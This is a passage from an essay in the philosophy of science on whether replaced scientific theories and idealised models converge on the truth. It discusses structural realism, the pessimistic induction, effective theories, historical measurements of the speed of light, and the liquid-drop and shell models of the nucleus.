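Barrett explains what survived of Newton's theory by means of a third theory, geometrized Newtonian gravitation. It keeps Newton's universal time but replaces the force with a curvature of spacetime, chosen so that an object on which no force acts follows exactly the path that Newton predicted. Newton's equation for gravity then becomes

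R_ab = 4πρt_ab,

where R_ab describes the curvature, ρ is the density of matter and t_ab measures time. Einstein's equation is

R_ab − ½Rg_ab = 8πT_ab.

In empty space, where ρ and T_ab are zero, both field equations reduce to R_ab = 0. A physicist can also recover Newton's theory from Einstein's in two steps. Letting the speed of light increase without bound gives the curved-spacetime version of Newton's theory, and translating its curvature back into force gives the original.

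Barrett concludes that there is no single sense in which Newton's theory is approximately true, and that calling two theories close is empty unless one specifies how they are close. Newton could not have specified how his theory was close to Einstein's, because he lacked the concepts. Physicists constructed the theory intermediate between the two only after they had Einstein's.

This approach also helps with Copernicus, whose theory isn't a special case of a later one. Galileo's claim that the Sun stands motionless at the centre of the world is false. But modern astronomers can turn "the Earth goes round the Sun" into a true statement much more easily than they can the Church's claim that the Sun goes round the Earth. The reverse would be true if the Earth had turned out to be far heavier than the Sun.

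Laudan sets a stricter test, under which an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new one contains everything the old one was about. Relativity has no ether, so nothing in it can approximate a statement about the ether's density. Even Newton's theory fails this test, because Einstein's has no gravitational force. Barrett's account is more informative because it lets us identify which parts of an old theory carried over, but only once the new theory exists. Barrett argues that quantum mechanics and special relativity can't both be true as they stand, and physicists don't yet know which parts of them a better theory will keep.

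### Equations that survive

In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall proposed that realists should believe in a theory's structure, meaning the relations its equations describe, but not in its account of what the related things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains that Worrall wanted to keep both the force of Putnam's argument and the lesson of history.

Worrall's example was the move from Fresnel's ether to James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field. Fresnel had a formula for how much light a surface reflects. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, the share is

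[sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)]²,

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r is its angle inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. Light that hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees continues at about 28 degrees, so the glass reflects 9.2 per cent of it. Fresnel derived this by thinking about vibrations in an elastic solid. Maxwell's theory has no vibrating solid but gives exactly the same formula.

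eCampusOntario gives the law of refraction as another example, because every accepted theory of light since the seventeenth century has contained some version of it. All these theories agree that the sines of the two angles keep a fixed ratio. But they have disagreed about what the ratio means. In Newton's theory, light enters water at an angle because its particles speed up, to 1.33 times their speed in air. In the wave theory it slows to about 75 per cent of that speed, and in 1850 Léon Foucault showed that it does slow down. The equation that linked the angles to the speeds had to be turned upside down. A structural realist in 1800 would have had no obvious reason to trust the first equation and doubt the second.

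Fresnel's formula is also an unusually favourable example for structural realists. Newton's equations survive only as approximations, and phlogiston theory had few equations that later theories could keep. The mathematician Max Newman raised a different problem in 1928. We learn very little from a theory if it tells us only that some relation with a certain pattern holds among unobservable things. Any three marbles stand in some relation that puts them in order, if we are free to invent the relation. Structural realists therefore need to claim that the relation is a real physical one, which brings them closer again to describing what things are like.

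### Believing only the working parts

Psillos offers realists another way to choose which parts of a theory to believe. In his view, a theory's success supports only the parts that scientists needed to derive its successful predictions, and the false parts may not have been among them.

One of Psillos's cases is the speed of sound. Newton's formula gave about 280 metres per second in air at freezing point, but the real figure is 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace realised that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmed air resists compression more strongly, which multiplies the speed by √1.4 and gives 331. Laplace believed that heat was a substance called caloric, but Psillos argues that the calculation needed only the trapped heat. The historian Hasok Chang argues that Laplace's reasoning did rely on caloric as a substance.

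We can rewrite Laplace's derivation of the speed of sound without caloric because we know what to leave out, but scientists at the time often didn't know which parts of their theories were unnecessary. Laudan notes that Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, and Maxwell understood the equations as well as anyone. If he couldn't recognise an unnecessary part of his theory, physicists today may not recognise the unnecessary parts of theirs. Psillos's approach is therefore more useful for explaining past successes than for deciding what to believe now.

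A third option is to relax the link between truth and existence. Hardin and Rosenberg's *In defense of convergent realism* (1982) argues that a theory might be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing, or that realists could be more generous about what those terms refer to. For instance, "ether" might have referred to the electromagnetic field, since that does the job of carrying light. But if doing the same job is enough, "crystalline sphere" might refer to gravity, which keeps the planets on their paths, and the terms of hardly any theory could fail to refer.

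### Counting the failures

Other realists object that Laudan chose his examples to make a point. *The Pessimistic Induction* (Mizrahi 2012) uses a random sample instead. Mizrahi searched three science dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the word "theory", found 124 instances and picked 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of the sampled theories, or 27 per cent counting those still in dispute. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi took another 40 from 1,046 entries on theoretical entities and classed 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned and 5 as debated.

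The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) points out that dictionaries of current science mostly list theories that survived, a bias that could be large. Suppose scientists once accepted 100 theories and gave up 75 of them, and a dictionary lists all 25 survivors but only 5 of the failures. Sampling from the dictionary would then give an estimated failure rate of 17 per cent instead of 75. The post also observes that if false theories succeed 15 or 27 per cent of the time, such a success is hardly a miracle.

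Mizrahi's second sample has further problems. Many of its entries, such as "oxidation" and "cell", aren't things that realists and their critics argue about. It also lists jumping genes as debated, although biologists have long accepted that some stretches of DNA move around the genome.

Fahrbach (2011), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, makes a stronger statistical case. The number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries, so scientists have done at least 80 per cent of all scientific work since 1950 and 95 per cent since 1915. They abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before 1915, during the first 5 per cent of that work. Theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, a period in which scientists published about three million papers in all. At that rate per paper, the six million papers now published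 each year should bring a change of theory every other month. Fahrbach says that the best theories, including evolution, the periodic table and the germ theory of disease, have instead been stable.

This shows that scientists don't overturn theories at a fixed rate per paper. It is less clear that they have tested the surviving theories in proportion to the number of papers, as Fahrbach assumes. His list of stable theories leaves out fundamental physics, which he says needs special treatment. The most dramatic replacements have been in that field. Laudan also mentions a more recent reversal that is not on his own list. Until the 1960s, most geologists explained mountains and oceans on the assumption that continents don't move sideways. Fahrbach could reply that this was never among the most successful theories, but he admits that he has no precise measure of success. Without one, it is tempting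 to judge a theory's success partly by whether it lasted.

Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that such arguments tacitly depend on the present being special. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, about 82 per cent of the work done by any date was done in the previous 50 years. A physicist in 1890 could have made the same point and added that Newton's mechanics had survived all that work.

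It is also not obvious what counts as one theory. Mizrahi asks whether modern evolutionary theory is one theory or several. The distribution of failures across fields matters too. Suppose there are 100 fields, each with one current theory, and scientists have discarded 300 others. Three quarters of all theories have failed, but if all 300 came from the same field, no theory has failed in the other 99.

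Counting past failures is more useful when the items counted are alike and were later tested in comparable ways. Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* cites a review of 49 highly cited clinical studies that had reported that a treatment worked. Larger or better studies later contradicted 16 per cent of them and found weaker effects in another 16 per cent. A doctor can use those figures when reading a new study of the same kind. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for theories of gravity, so history can't supply the probability that general relativity will be replaced. But a historical case can refute a universal claim, and the bright spot in the shadow shows that a theory can make a startling correct prediction while being wrong about what exists.

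### Whether the changes have a direction

Thomas Kuhn, the historian who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), accepted that science gets better at solving problems. He thought Newton's mechanics was a better tool than Aristotle's, and Einstein's better than Newton's. But he saw "no coherent direction of ontological development" in this sequence, meaning that the theories did not steadily approach a correct list of what exists. He wrote that Einstein's general relativity is in some important respects closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. Theories of light show a similar pattern. Physicists described light as particles, then as waves in an ether, then as waves without an ether, and then brought particles back.

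Kuhn compared science to the evolution of species, which adapt to their surroundings without moving toward a goal. This comparison fits fundamental physics better than it fits anatomy or chemistry. Doctors, for example, have never returned to Galen's theory that the liver makes blood from food. Even in physics, predictions have clearly become more accurate, as those for Mercury's orbit show.

Scientists may also replace theories because they want to know something new. Wray's *Discarded theories* (2019) argues that every theory represents only part of the world, and that scientists almost inevitably start to study things it was never meant to explain. On this view, we should expect scientists to discard many successful theories, even if those theories answered the questions of their time well.

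Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists usually support a theory by eliminating its rivals, but can eliminate only the rivals they have thought of. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that the body's cells send tiny particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. His evidence didn't rule out this explanation, and later biologists adopted it. Stanford finds the same failure repeatedly and infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

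The gambler who had only two models of a coin was in the same position, except that a gambler can check whether the favourite model fits. A theory in Stanford's cases might pass every check available at the time. His argument is strongest where elimination is the only evidence, as with the ultimate constituents of matter, and much weaker where scientists can examine something in several independent ways. Biologists can see bacteria, grow them and kill them, so their belief in bacteria doesn't rest only on having run out of other explanations for disease.

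### Why false theories keep working

Physicists can often explain why a wrong theory succeeds, and the colour of the sky is a simple example. In 1871 Lord Rayleigh worked out how very small particles in the air scatter sunlight. The height of the scattered wave, compared with the incoming one, should grow with the particle's volume V and shrink with the distance d from it. But V/d is an area, and the ratio of two heights has no units, so it has to be divided by another area. The only other length available is the wavelength λ, so the ratio must be proportional to

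V / (dλ²).

Brightness depends on the square of the height, so it is proportional to 1/λ⁴. Blue light at 450 nanometres therefore scatters about four times as strongly as red light at 650.

Rayleigh first derived his law of scattering by treating light as vibrations in an elastic ether. He later derived the same law from Maxwell's theory, and then applied it to air molecules instead of suspended particles. The law survived because it hardly depends on what light is made of or what is inside the particle, provided the particle is much smaller than the wavelength. Cloud droplets are too big for the law to apply, so they scatter all colours about equally and clouds look white.

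Physicists call a theory that works within a limited range an effective theory. In 1934 Enrico Fermi described radioactive beta decay as four particles meeting at a point. In fact, another particle, the W, carries the force between them. Leaving out the W introduces a relative error of roughly (E/M)² in the predictions, where E is the energy involved and M is the W's mass expressed as an energy, about 80,400 million electronvolts. At one million electronvolts, that error is less than one part in a billion. Fermi's theory, with later amendments, was therefore accurate for decades before physicists found the W in 1983. It fails at energies close to the W's mass.

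This gives realists some help, because it lets them say in advance where a theory should hold and roughly how large its errors will be. But it also weakens Putnam's argument. If almost any small-scale account would have produced the same large-scale success, that success is little evidence for the account scientists believed. The reasoning can also fail. Similar estimates of the energy of empty space exceed the measured value by at least fifty orders of magnitude, and physicists don't know why.

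Machta and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, found something similar in models with many adjustable numbers, or parameters. They calculated that the predictions respond strongly to small changes in a few combinations of parameters, called stiff, and hardly at all to small changes in the rest, called sloppy. In models of the chemistry of cells, the effects of the most and least important combinations often differ by a factor of more than a million.

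One example is a particle that hops at random along a line. Suppose particle A always hops one place, left or right with equal chance. Particle B stays put three quarters of the time and otherwise hops two places, also left or right with equal chance. An observer could tell them apart after a single step. But after 100 steps, A has a 5.69 per cent chance of being at least 20 places from its start, and B has a 5.71 per cent chance. By then the chances depend almost entirely on the average and the spread of the hops, which are the same for both particles.

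Someone with the wrong hopping rule can therefore predict the later positions almost perfectly, and exposing the mistake from those positions would take an enormous amount of data. The predictions do establish the average and the spread. Machta and colleagues argue that this is why science can succeed without the microscopic details. Some predictions are sensitive to the rule, however, and an experimenter who wants to identify it should watch the first few hops.

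### Measured constants

Physicists' estimates of constants have converged even while the theories around them changed. Peirce used the speed of light as his example of results moving towards a destined centre. In 1862 Foucault believed he was measuring the speed of waves in the ether, but later physicists kept refining his number after they gave up the ether. The table compares six well-known values with the modern one, 299,792.458 kilometres per second, which has been exact by definition since 1983.

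| Year and source | Value (km/s) | Stated error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862, Foucault | 298,000 | 500 | 1,792 |
| 1879, Michelson | 299,910 | 50 | 118 |
| 1926, Michelson | 299,796 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1941, Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 1958, Froome | 299,792.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1972, Evenson and colleagues | 299,792.4562 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 |

The actual error in measurements of the speed of light fell by a factor of about a million, but not steadily. The value that the physicist Raymond Birge recommended in 1941 was further from the truth than Michelson's result fifteen years earlier. Several experiments in between had given values from about 299,768 to 299,778 kilometres per second, which agreed well with one another but were all too low.

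Four of the six actual errors are larger than the stated ones. Six chosen values are weak evidence, but Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) compared many historical measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainty. One possible reason is that experimenters look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value and stop looking when it agrees.

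Measurements still disagree more often than their stated uncertainties predict. In *Not Normal* (2017), David Bailey examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in fields including medicine and particle physics. If errors followed the normal distribution, two results would differ by at least five times their combined uncertainty less than once in a million comparisons. Bailey found that such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common. In 1998, the committee that recommends values for physical constants widened its stated uncertainty for the gravitational constant about twelvefold because new measurements disagreed so badly.

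## Whether models should be judged as true or false at all

The dispute over replaced theories assumes that a theory can be true, false or close to the truth. Some people think these are the wrong words for a model. The statistician David Cox complained in 1995 that it is unhelpful to say all models are wrong, because models are meant to simplify. Another statistician, Michael Steele, compared models to city maps, which aren't wrong if they leave out the trees but are wrong if they misplace a street. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* reverses Box's remark: "Most models are correct, that's why they are useful".

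Cox's complaint is easy to accept when a model only leaves things out. Anyone who also wants to defend idealisations needs to explain what a modeller is claiming about the world.

### Three accounts of a car jump

Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, imagine a stunt planner who has to get a car across London's Tower Bridge while it is half open. The planner pictures a perfect sphere that moves up one ramp, flies across the gap in a vacuum and lands on the other ramp. If the bridge has length l and each half is raised to an angle α, the sphere needs a speed of at least

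v = √[g l (1 − cos α) / sin 2α],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 60-metre bridge raised to 30 degrees, the gap is 8 metres and the minimum speed is about 34 kilometres an hour. But the car isn't a sphere, and London isn't in a vacuum.

The philosopher Ronald Giere would say that the model is neither true nor false, because it is more like an object than a statement. He would apply those terms to the planner's claim that the car resembles the model in certain respects and to a certain degree. The claim that air resistance will shorten the jump by less than 10 centimetres is true, since the real figure is about 1 centimetre. It would be false to claim that the whole car will leave the ramp at once, as the sphere does, because the front wheels leave first and the nose starts to drop.

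Uskali Mäki holds that a model can be true about the factor it isolates. Leaving the air out of a model of a falling object is like pumping it out of a laboratory chamber, and the model is true if it gets the effect of gravity right. On this account, a wrong value for gravity would be an error, but leaving out the air is not. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes related accounts, which defend idealisations one at a time by showing that each distorts only irrelevant features. This approach works well when causes add up, but badly when they interact. For example, sugar makes warm yeast ferment but does little for yeast near freezing, so there is no single effect of sugar for a model that ignores temperature to get right.

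Frigg and Nguyen (2018), in *The turn of the valve*, call their account DEKI, after its four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. The sphere stands for the car, and the model highlights one feature, the minimum speed. The planner uses a key, like the scale of a map, to turn that feature into a claim about cars, then applies the claim to the real one. The key might be "add a quarter to the sphere's speed", which gives 43 kilometres an hour. The key doesn't use the vacuum, so the planner isn't claiming that London has no air. The planner makes an error only if the translated claim is false. If someone had measured the angle as 30 degrees when it was 60, the car would need at least 66 kilometres an hour, and at 43 it would fall into the Thames.

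The key for translating facts about a model into claims about its target can be far from obvious. A model ship one hundredth the length of the real one has to move at a tenth of the real speed to make waves of the same shape, so 2 knots in the tank represents 20 knots at sea. Economists have used the Phillips–Newlyn machine, in which flowing water represents flowing money, and nobody counts the physical difference between water and money as an error in the model. Frigg suggests in *Getting Serious about Keys* that most models in mechanics use "limit keys", meaning that the model describes what real systems approach as a factor such as friction shrinks towards zero.

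All of these accounts still rely on truth and falsehood, but they apply them to the claims people make with a model instead of to the model itself, and those claims can be more or less accurate. Giere's "degrees" need a measure of closeness, so Miller's problem of which quantities to compare comes back. The key adds another difficulty, because a modeller could rescue any model by changing the key. Nguyen and Frigg point out that even an empty barrel can represent a ship, though badly. If a shipbuilder corrected every result from the barrel until it matched the ship, the final claims would be accurate, but the barrel would have contributed nothing. So we have to judge a model and its key together.

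### Falsehoods that help people understand

On these accounts, idealisations are harmless. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that some are beneficial. Biologists, for instance, often assume that a population is infinite. Suppose a variant with a 1 per cent reproductive advantage makes up half the copies of a gene. In an infinite population, the variant's share rises to 50.25 per cent in one generation. In a real population with 100 copies of the gene, chance alone typically moves the share up or down by 5 percentage points, which hides the effect of the advantage.

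Elgin also describes a model of a drip from a tap. Just before the drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. The model shows why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. An exact calculation for each liquid and tap would get every shape right, but someone reading the results might never notice that gravity made no difference.

The ideal gas law is Elgin's clearest case for the question of convergence. It is the first term of a series,

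pV / (nRT) = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the temperature, and B and C depend on the gas. Physicists can make the result more precise by adding terms. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the extra terms change the answer by about half a per cent. At 50 atmospheres they change it by about 30 per cent. This is a sequence of wrong models that does close in on the behaviour of a real gas, yet scientists still use the first one. Elgin's reason is that people expect what they are told to be relevant, so terms that don't matter mislead them.

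Elgin compares idealised models to calculus, which lets scientists do things they couldn't do before. She expects science to need such models however far it advances, and denies that they only compensate for the limits of our minds.

The examples don't quite establish this. The biologist learns a truth from the infinite population, that the variant would gain a quarter of a percentage point if chance had no effect. The physicist learns that gravity doesn't affect the shape of the drop as it breaks. The false assumptions helped them find these truths, but needn't be part of what they now know. Elgin agrees that the patterns are real, so the disagreement is about whether scientists could ever state them all without the false assumptions.

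### How a false model can lead to a better one

William Wimsatt is more interested in falsehoods that scientists find and remove. His *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* lists seven ways models can be false and twelve uses for them. He says scientists can learn from a model's failure if they can trace it to a particular part of the model. They rarely learn much from a model that is wrong about what exists, or from a formula that merely fits the data.

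His main example is gene mapping in fruit flies. In 1911 Thomas Hunt Morgan proposed that paired chromosomes wind round each other and exchange segments, so genes further apart get separated more often. Two years later Alfred Sturtevant used this idea to put six genes in order along a chromosome. If gene B lies between A and C, the separation rate for A and C should be the sum of the rates for A and B and for B and C. This was true for genes close together, but for distant genes the rate was lower than the sum. Sturtevant could explain the shortfall by double exchanges. If the chromosomes exchange segments twice between A and C, the two genes end up together again and a breeder counts no separation.

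In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane described two extreme cases. If chromosomes are too rigid to exchange segments twice, the separation rate R equals the distance D on the genetic map. If they are perfectly flexible, exchanges happen independently and

R = ½(1 − e^(−2D)).

| Map distance | Separation rate, rigid chromosome | Separation rate, flexible chromosome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 16.5% |
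| 0.5 | 50% | 31.6% |

Both models are false, but together they gave limits for the real case. Sturtevant had already found fewer double exchanges than he would have if exchanges were independent, and inferred that one exchange prevents another nearby. In the 1930s, biologists learned to match genes to visible bands on the giant chromosomes in the flies' salivary glands. Sturtevant's kind of map turned out to have the genes in the right order, but its distances were not to scale because exchanges are more common in some stretches of the chromosome than in others.

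This is better evidence for convergence than a run of improving predictions, because the microscope provided an independent check on the result. It also shows that the method needs a way to trace a specific shortfall to a specific missing cause. The geneticists could do this, but climate modellers often can't, because errors in different parts of a model may cancel.

### Judging a model by its purpose

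Box asked whether a model is useful, and *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) defines usefulness as adequacy for a purpose. A model is adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if people using it that way would be very likely to achieve the purpose. For example, a model for forecasting whether a hurricane will raise the sea above a dangerous level in the next 48 hours is adequate if forecasters using it with their usual methods and data would nearly always get the answer right. Parker also defines a weaker kind of adequacy, which requires success on only a single occasion and may be due to luck.

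A more accurate model can be less adequate. Its equations may be so complicated that users can't see the explanation in them. A false assumption may be harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions but amplify the errors with another. Parker describes a study of water policy for the Rhine delta up to 2100, in which the researchers needed a model fast enough to test many policies in a limited time.

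Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright, in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, go further and argue that a theory can do its job even if most of its predictions about observable things are wrong. Similarly, someone who wants to cut bread is better off with a bread knife than with a Swiss Army knife that does many jobs but cuts bread badly.

Judging a model by its purpose may seem to let its makers excuse any failure. If a flood model fails, its makers could say they only wanted to raise awareness of floods. Parker's advice might seem to encourage this, because she suggests that when nobody can tell whether a climate model predicts warming to within a stated margin, we ask whether it can at least show what is possible.

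But once someone has fixed a model's purpose, whether the model achieves it is a matter of fact, not the modeller's choice. A modeller who switches to an easier purpose concedes that the model hasn't been shown to achieve the first. Judging a model by its purpose can also justify rejecting it for some uses. Some climate models in the CMIP6 generation implied much more warming than decades of earlier research had. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* describes how scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. A single verdict of "true" or "false" on each model could not have justified that difference.

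The reply is weaker when nobody can check the result, as with a climate projection for 2100. Modellers have to argue that the model will work in new conditions, and their best argument is usually that it represents the main causes accurately. So accuracy still matters, even if the purpose decides which parts need to be accurate. The purpose may also be unknown. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor test when some scientists produce the data and others use them.

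### Two pictures of the atomic nucleus

Using different models for different purposes causes no trouble if the models describe different things, but nuclear physicists use models that contradict each other about the same thing, the atomic nucleus. In the liquid-drop model, which Heyde (2013) traces to 1935 and 1936, the protons and neutrons interact strongly with their neighbours, like molecules in a drop of water. In the shell model, each proton or neutron moves almost freely in its own orbit. According to *Models of the Nucleus*, the drop model explains fission and scattering, while the shell model explains nuclear decay and what happens when a single particle gains energy.

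The drop model gives a formula for the energy that binds a nucleus, with terms for its volume, its surface and the electrical repulsion between protons. With one standard set of coefficients, the formula implies that splitting uranium-236 into equal halves releases about 184 million electronvolts, within about 5 per cent of the value from measured masses. But FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Shell model* notes that nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. The shell model explains these numbers as full shells. The table shows what happens on either side of 126.

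| Energy needed to remove one neutron (million electronvolts) | Measured | Drop formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-208, with 126 neutrons | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Lead-209, with 127 neutrons | 3.9 | 5.3 |

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in 2011 that this kind of inconsistency is a sign that physicists lack a proper theoretical understanding of the nucleus. The nucleus is the hardest case for anyone who thinks that models converge, because physicists have kept both models for decades instead of replacing one with the other.

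Perspectivists hold that different models are partial views of one world. A cylinder looks like a circle from the end and a rectangle from the side, but these views don't conflict, because a single shape explains both. To apply this to the nucleus, physicists need a similar account of how one object could look like a drop in some experiments and a set of orbits in others. Without one, calling the models perspectives doesn't resolve the contradiction between them.

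Instrumentalists hold that models are only tools for prediction, and tools can't contradict each other. This removes the problem, but Wimsatt objects that it takes for granted that a false model can be an effective tool instead of explaining how. An instrumentalist can record that the drop formula fails at 126 neutrons but can't explain why. Bas van Fraassen holds a milder view, that science aims to be right about what people can observe. He too can accept both nuclear models for their predictions without believing either picture of the nucleus.

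Realists have to say that at least one of the pictures is false, and then explain why both succeed. Physicists can explain much of that success. Two neutrons can't occupy the same quantum state, and in an undisturbed nucleus nearly all the low-energy states are full. Colliding particles would have almost no empty states to move into, so they move almost freely even though the forces between them are strong. The nucleus as a whole still has a nearly constant density and a surface, as a drop does. Physicists also combine the models by adding shell corrections to the drop formula. This typically brings its errors below 1 million electronvolts for heavy nuclei whose total binding energy is well over 1,000 million electronvolts.

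A modest form of realism therefore does best here. The evidence supports protons, neutrons and their measured energies much more strongly than it supports a literal drop or literal orbits. Wimsatt defends a "local realism" of this sort, in which scientists believe in things they can detect in several independent ways. Elgin's view is also compatible with realism about such things, though she holds that science can only describe them from a particular point of view.

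### What models converge to if there is no territory

Realists assume that there is a nucleus for the models to describe. Alfred Korzybski's 1931 saying that a map is not the territory likewise assumes that there is a world to map. Some people would rather not make this assumption. In one online debate, a sceptic agreed that models' predictions of observations had become less wrong. An opponent asked what the models had been converging to if there was no territory. The sceptic replied that they needn't be converging to anything, since each new model raises more questions than it answers and the process may never end. The sceptic added that people never perceive the world directly, because even seeing a cat takes many layers of processing in the eye and brain.

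A mathematical sequence can converge on something that is not one of its members. The numbers 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on are all fractions, but they approach the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. Someone who knew only about fractions could see that the numbers were getting closer together but couldn't name the number they were approaching. A realist can say, similarly, that models converge on a world that is not itself a model. But a sceptic can accept that the models' predictions are converging and still decline to say what they converge on, so convergence alone doesn't settle whether the realist is right.

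A better argument for realism is that something must produce our observations. Without a territory, it is hard to explain why predictions ever fail, or why people with different instruments get the same result. The realist also needn't claim that anyone could map the whole territory. Imagine creatures living inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. They could never list the state of every cell, but they could work out the rules, which would hold whether or not anyone discovered them. The sceptic may answer that we can describe the whole grid only because we are outside it, and nobody is outside our universe. That is a reason to be less certain of our maps, but it doesn't show that the territory doesn't exist.

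Truth could also be defined as successful prediction. However, a clock stopped at ten o'clock gives the right time to anyone who looks at it only at ten, and we wouldn't call it a good clock. A defender of the definition can reply that the clock is wrong at every other time. But that reply counts predictions nobody has checked, and it is hard to say what makes those right or wrong without appealing to the system the model describes.

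*Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* raises a different doubt, about whether there is any distance between a belief and reality for us to close. Suppose a football fan gives a shot a 30 per cent chance of going in. The shot either goes in or doesn't. If one in ten similar shots goes in, we could compare the fan's 30 per cent with 10 per cent, but this only compares two models, because someone had to choose which shots count as similar. That is a fair point about a single shot, but over a season we can score the fan's forecasts against the goals. If a tenth of the shots go in, forecasting 10 per cent every time gives an average log-loss of 0.325, and forecasting 30 per cent gives 0.441. Lower is better, so we can tell that 10 per cent is the better forecast without knowing the true probability of any shot.

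### Why a complete model would be useless

Even if there is one world to describe, nobody would have much use for a complete description of it. In an 1893 novel, Lewis Carroll described a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. Farmers complained that it would cover the country and block the sunlight, so people used the country itself as the map.

Scientists face a version of this problem called Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, who published a computer simulation of a firm in 1963. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as puzzling as the system itself. Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Physics make the same point about the nucleus: its full quantum description would be too complicated to be useful even if physicists could calculate it.

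A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Reading out the position and velocity of each one, at a billion numbers a second, would take almost five million years, and anyone who wanted the pressure would still have to calculate it from the list. The ideal gas law lets them calculate it from only the amount of gas, its volume and its temperature.

The paradox is mainly about understanding. A computer could use a model that no person understood and still produce a good forecast, as long as it finished in time to be useful, which for a ten-day weather forecast means in less than ten days.

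Accuracy still matters, despite the paradox. Harry Beck's 1931 design for the London Underground map straightened the lines and distorted the distances, which made it easier to plan a journey. In *Maps, models, and representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) argue that maps represent in the same way as models, so a reader needs the right key to interpret them. A passenger who measures the map with a ruler to find the distance between two stations is using the wrong key. But the map works only because it shows the stations in the right order.
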